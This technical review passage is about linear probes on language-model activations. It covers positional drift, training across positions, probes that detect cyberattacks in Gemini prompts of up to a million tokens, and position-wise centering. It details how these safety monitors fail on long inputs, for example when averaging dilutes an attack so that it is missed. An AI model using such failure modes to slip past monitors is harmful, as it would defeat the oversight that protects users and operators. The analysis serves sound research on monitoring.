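In *Latent Undertow* (2026), typos reduced the share of targets that a probe detected by 12.0 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 1%, and changing the threshold alone could not recover the loss. Training on text with typos reduced the loss to 3.7 points. Adding a fixed ending to the input and reading the activation there reduced it to 0.6 points. The fixed ending works because the disturbance from a typo fades over later tokens. Positional drift may not fade, so the same method might not correct it.

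### Training on varied positions

A probe can also learn to avoid directions that change with position if its training data include many positions. For two groups with the same covariance, the best linear direction is

$$w \propto (\Sigma_W+\Sigma_P)^{-1}\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the group means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within a group at one position, and $\Sigma_P$ is the covariance of the positional offsets. The offsets therefore act as extra noise.

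Suppose two coordinates distinguish two groups equally well, with group means of ±1 and a noise variance of 1. The second coordinate also has a positional offset, whose variance across positions is 4. A probe trained at a single position gives both coordinates the same weight. Training across positions reduces the second coordinate's weight to one-fifth of the first's. If the noise and offsets are normally distributed, this raises AUROC over all positions from 88% to 94%. Subtracting the exact offset would raise it to 98%, because the probe could then use both coordinates fully.

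The data must contain labeled examples in every range of positions. A researcher can create these by placing short labeled passages after filler text. The training set needs several kinds of filler, because a probe trained with only one kind may learn to ignore only that kind. The labels must also be independent of position. Enouen and Galhotra achieved this in one of their probing tasks by randomly assigning objects to places in a list.

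Training on varied positions may also help a probe that scores every token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that directions fitted at the last token transferred poorly to other tokens, but it did not test directions fitted on all tokens.

### The production probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of probes on very long inputs, using probes to detect cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single-turn attacks in their training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, they surrounded requests with code from software repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attacks appeared at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

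They used activations from the middle layer. Besides linear probes that average the token scores or take the highest moving average, they tested these designs:

- An attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token.
- MultiMax uses several sets of scores, takes the highest token score in each and adds them.
- Rolling attention calculates a weighted average in every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest.
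- AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, tested about 2,500 other designs. Its best one uses both the highest and the lowest values across tokens.

For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The table gives the main results. The test error is a weighted average of nine error rates on short prompts, long prompts, conversations and attempts to evade detection, with most of the weight on false alarms for ordinary prompts.

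| Design | Training inputs | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | Short | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | Short | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | Short | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | Short | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | Short | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | Short | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
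| Attention | Short and long | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe trained on short inputs raised no false alarms on long ones and missed most attacks, as would be expected if its weighted average diluted the attack. This is the opposite of their claim that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs.

Including long inputs in training solved most of this problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The AlphaEvolve design, trained on short inputs, came within 0.15 percentage points of the test error achieved by training with long ones. But the search used errors on long inputs to choose between designs, so long inputs still influenced the result.

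Small differences in test error mean little here because the uncertainty is wide and the published totals match a lower weight for missed attacks than the paper describes. Applying the described weights to the published error rates gives totals of about 3.9% for the probe trained on long inputs, 4.2% for the AlphaEvolve design and 3.6% for a version of rolling attention trained only on short inputs.

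Pooling accounts for most of the improvement in detecting long attacks. Almost all of the linear probe's misses disappeared when the researchers changed only how they combined its token scores. Attacks at the beginning of a prompt are clearer evidence, because their activations can't depend on the code that follows and so positional drift can't affect them. If a third of the attacks were at the beginning, the averaging probe missed at least 97% of those.

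The increase in false alarms could also easily arise without drift, because longer prompts give the probe more chances to raise one. The linear probe with the highest moving average raised alarms on 1.01% of ordinary short prompts. If those prompts had about 1,000 tokens and every stretch of 1,000 tokens had the same independent chance of an alarm, almost every prompt of 900,000 tokens would raise one. The actual rate was 13.55%. The comparison is rough because alarms probably cluster and repository code differs from user requests.

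Some of the changes could still have corrected drift. The AlphaEvolve design applies LayerNorm to each activation, which removes differences in norm, and training on long inputs could teach a probe to ignore positional directions. Kramár and colleagues did not test either effect separately. Their main results also combine scores for attacks at all three places in the input. Comparing the token scores of the same attack at the beginning and the end of the input would directly test for drift.

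### Direct tests of position-wise centering

No one seems to have tested whether subtracting each position's mean activation improves a language-model probe. One could test this by training a probe on early positions and applying it to later ones, with and without the correction. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* subtracts only one global mean.

The closest evidence comes from image models. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Some of the models' strongest principal components varied mainly with a patch's location, and responded similarly to photographs and synthetic noise. The researchers' correction, SOAP, projects out the components that respond most similarly to the two kinds of image.

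When each patch was labeled using the most similar patches in other images, measured by cosine similarity, SOAP improved the overlap between predicted and true regions by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points in all six models. With a linear classifier trained for the same task, SOAP changed the overlap by at most 0.1 points. The overlap for a model that SOAP left unchanged varied by 0.07 points between training runs, so SOAP's effect on linear classifiers was negligible.

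Some of the larger improvements in the paper have a cause other than SOAP. When outlining the main object in an image, the model CAPI's overlap rose from 66% to 78% with both SOAP and a new rule for choosing the foreground. SOAP alone raised it only to 68%, and lowered the overlap for another model, DINOv3, from 29% to 25%.

These results support giving priority to correcting cosine readouts over linear classifiers, which can learn to ignore irrelevant directions. However, the linear classifiers were trained on every patch location. A probe trained only on short texts cannot learn how activations change at later positions, so it could benefit more from a correction.
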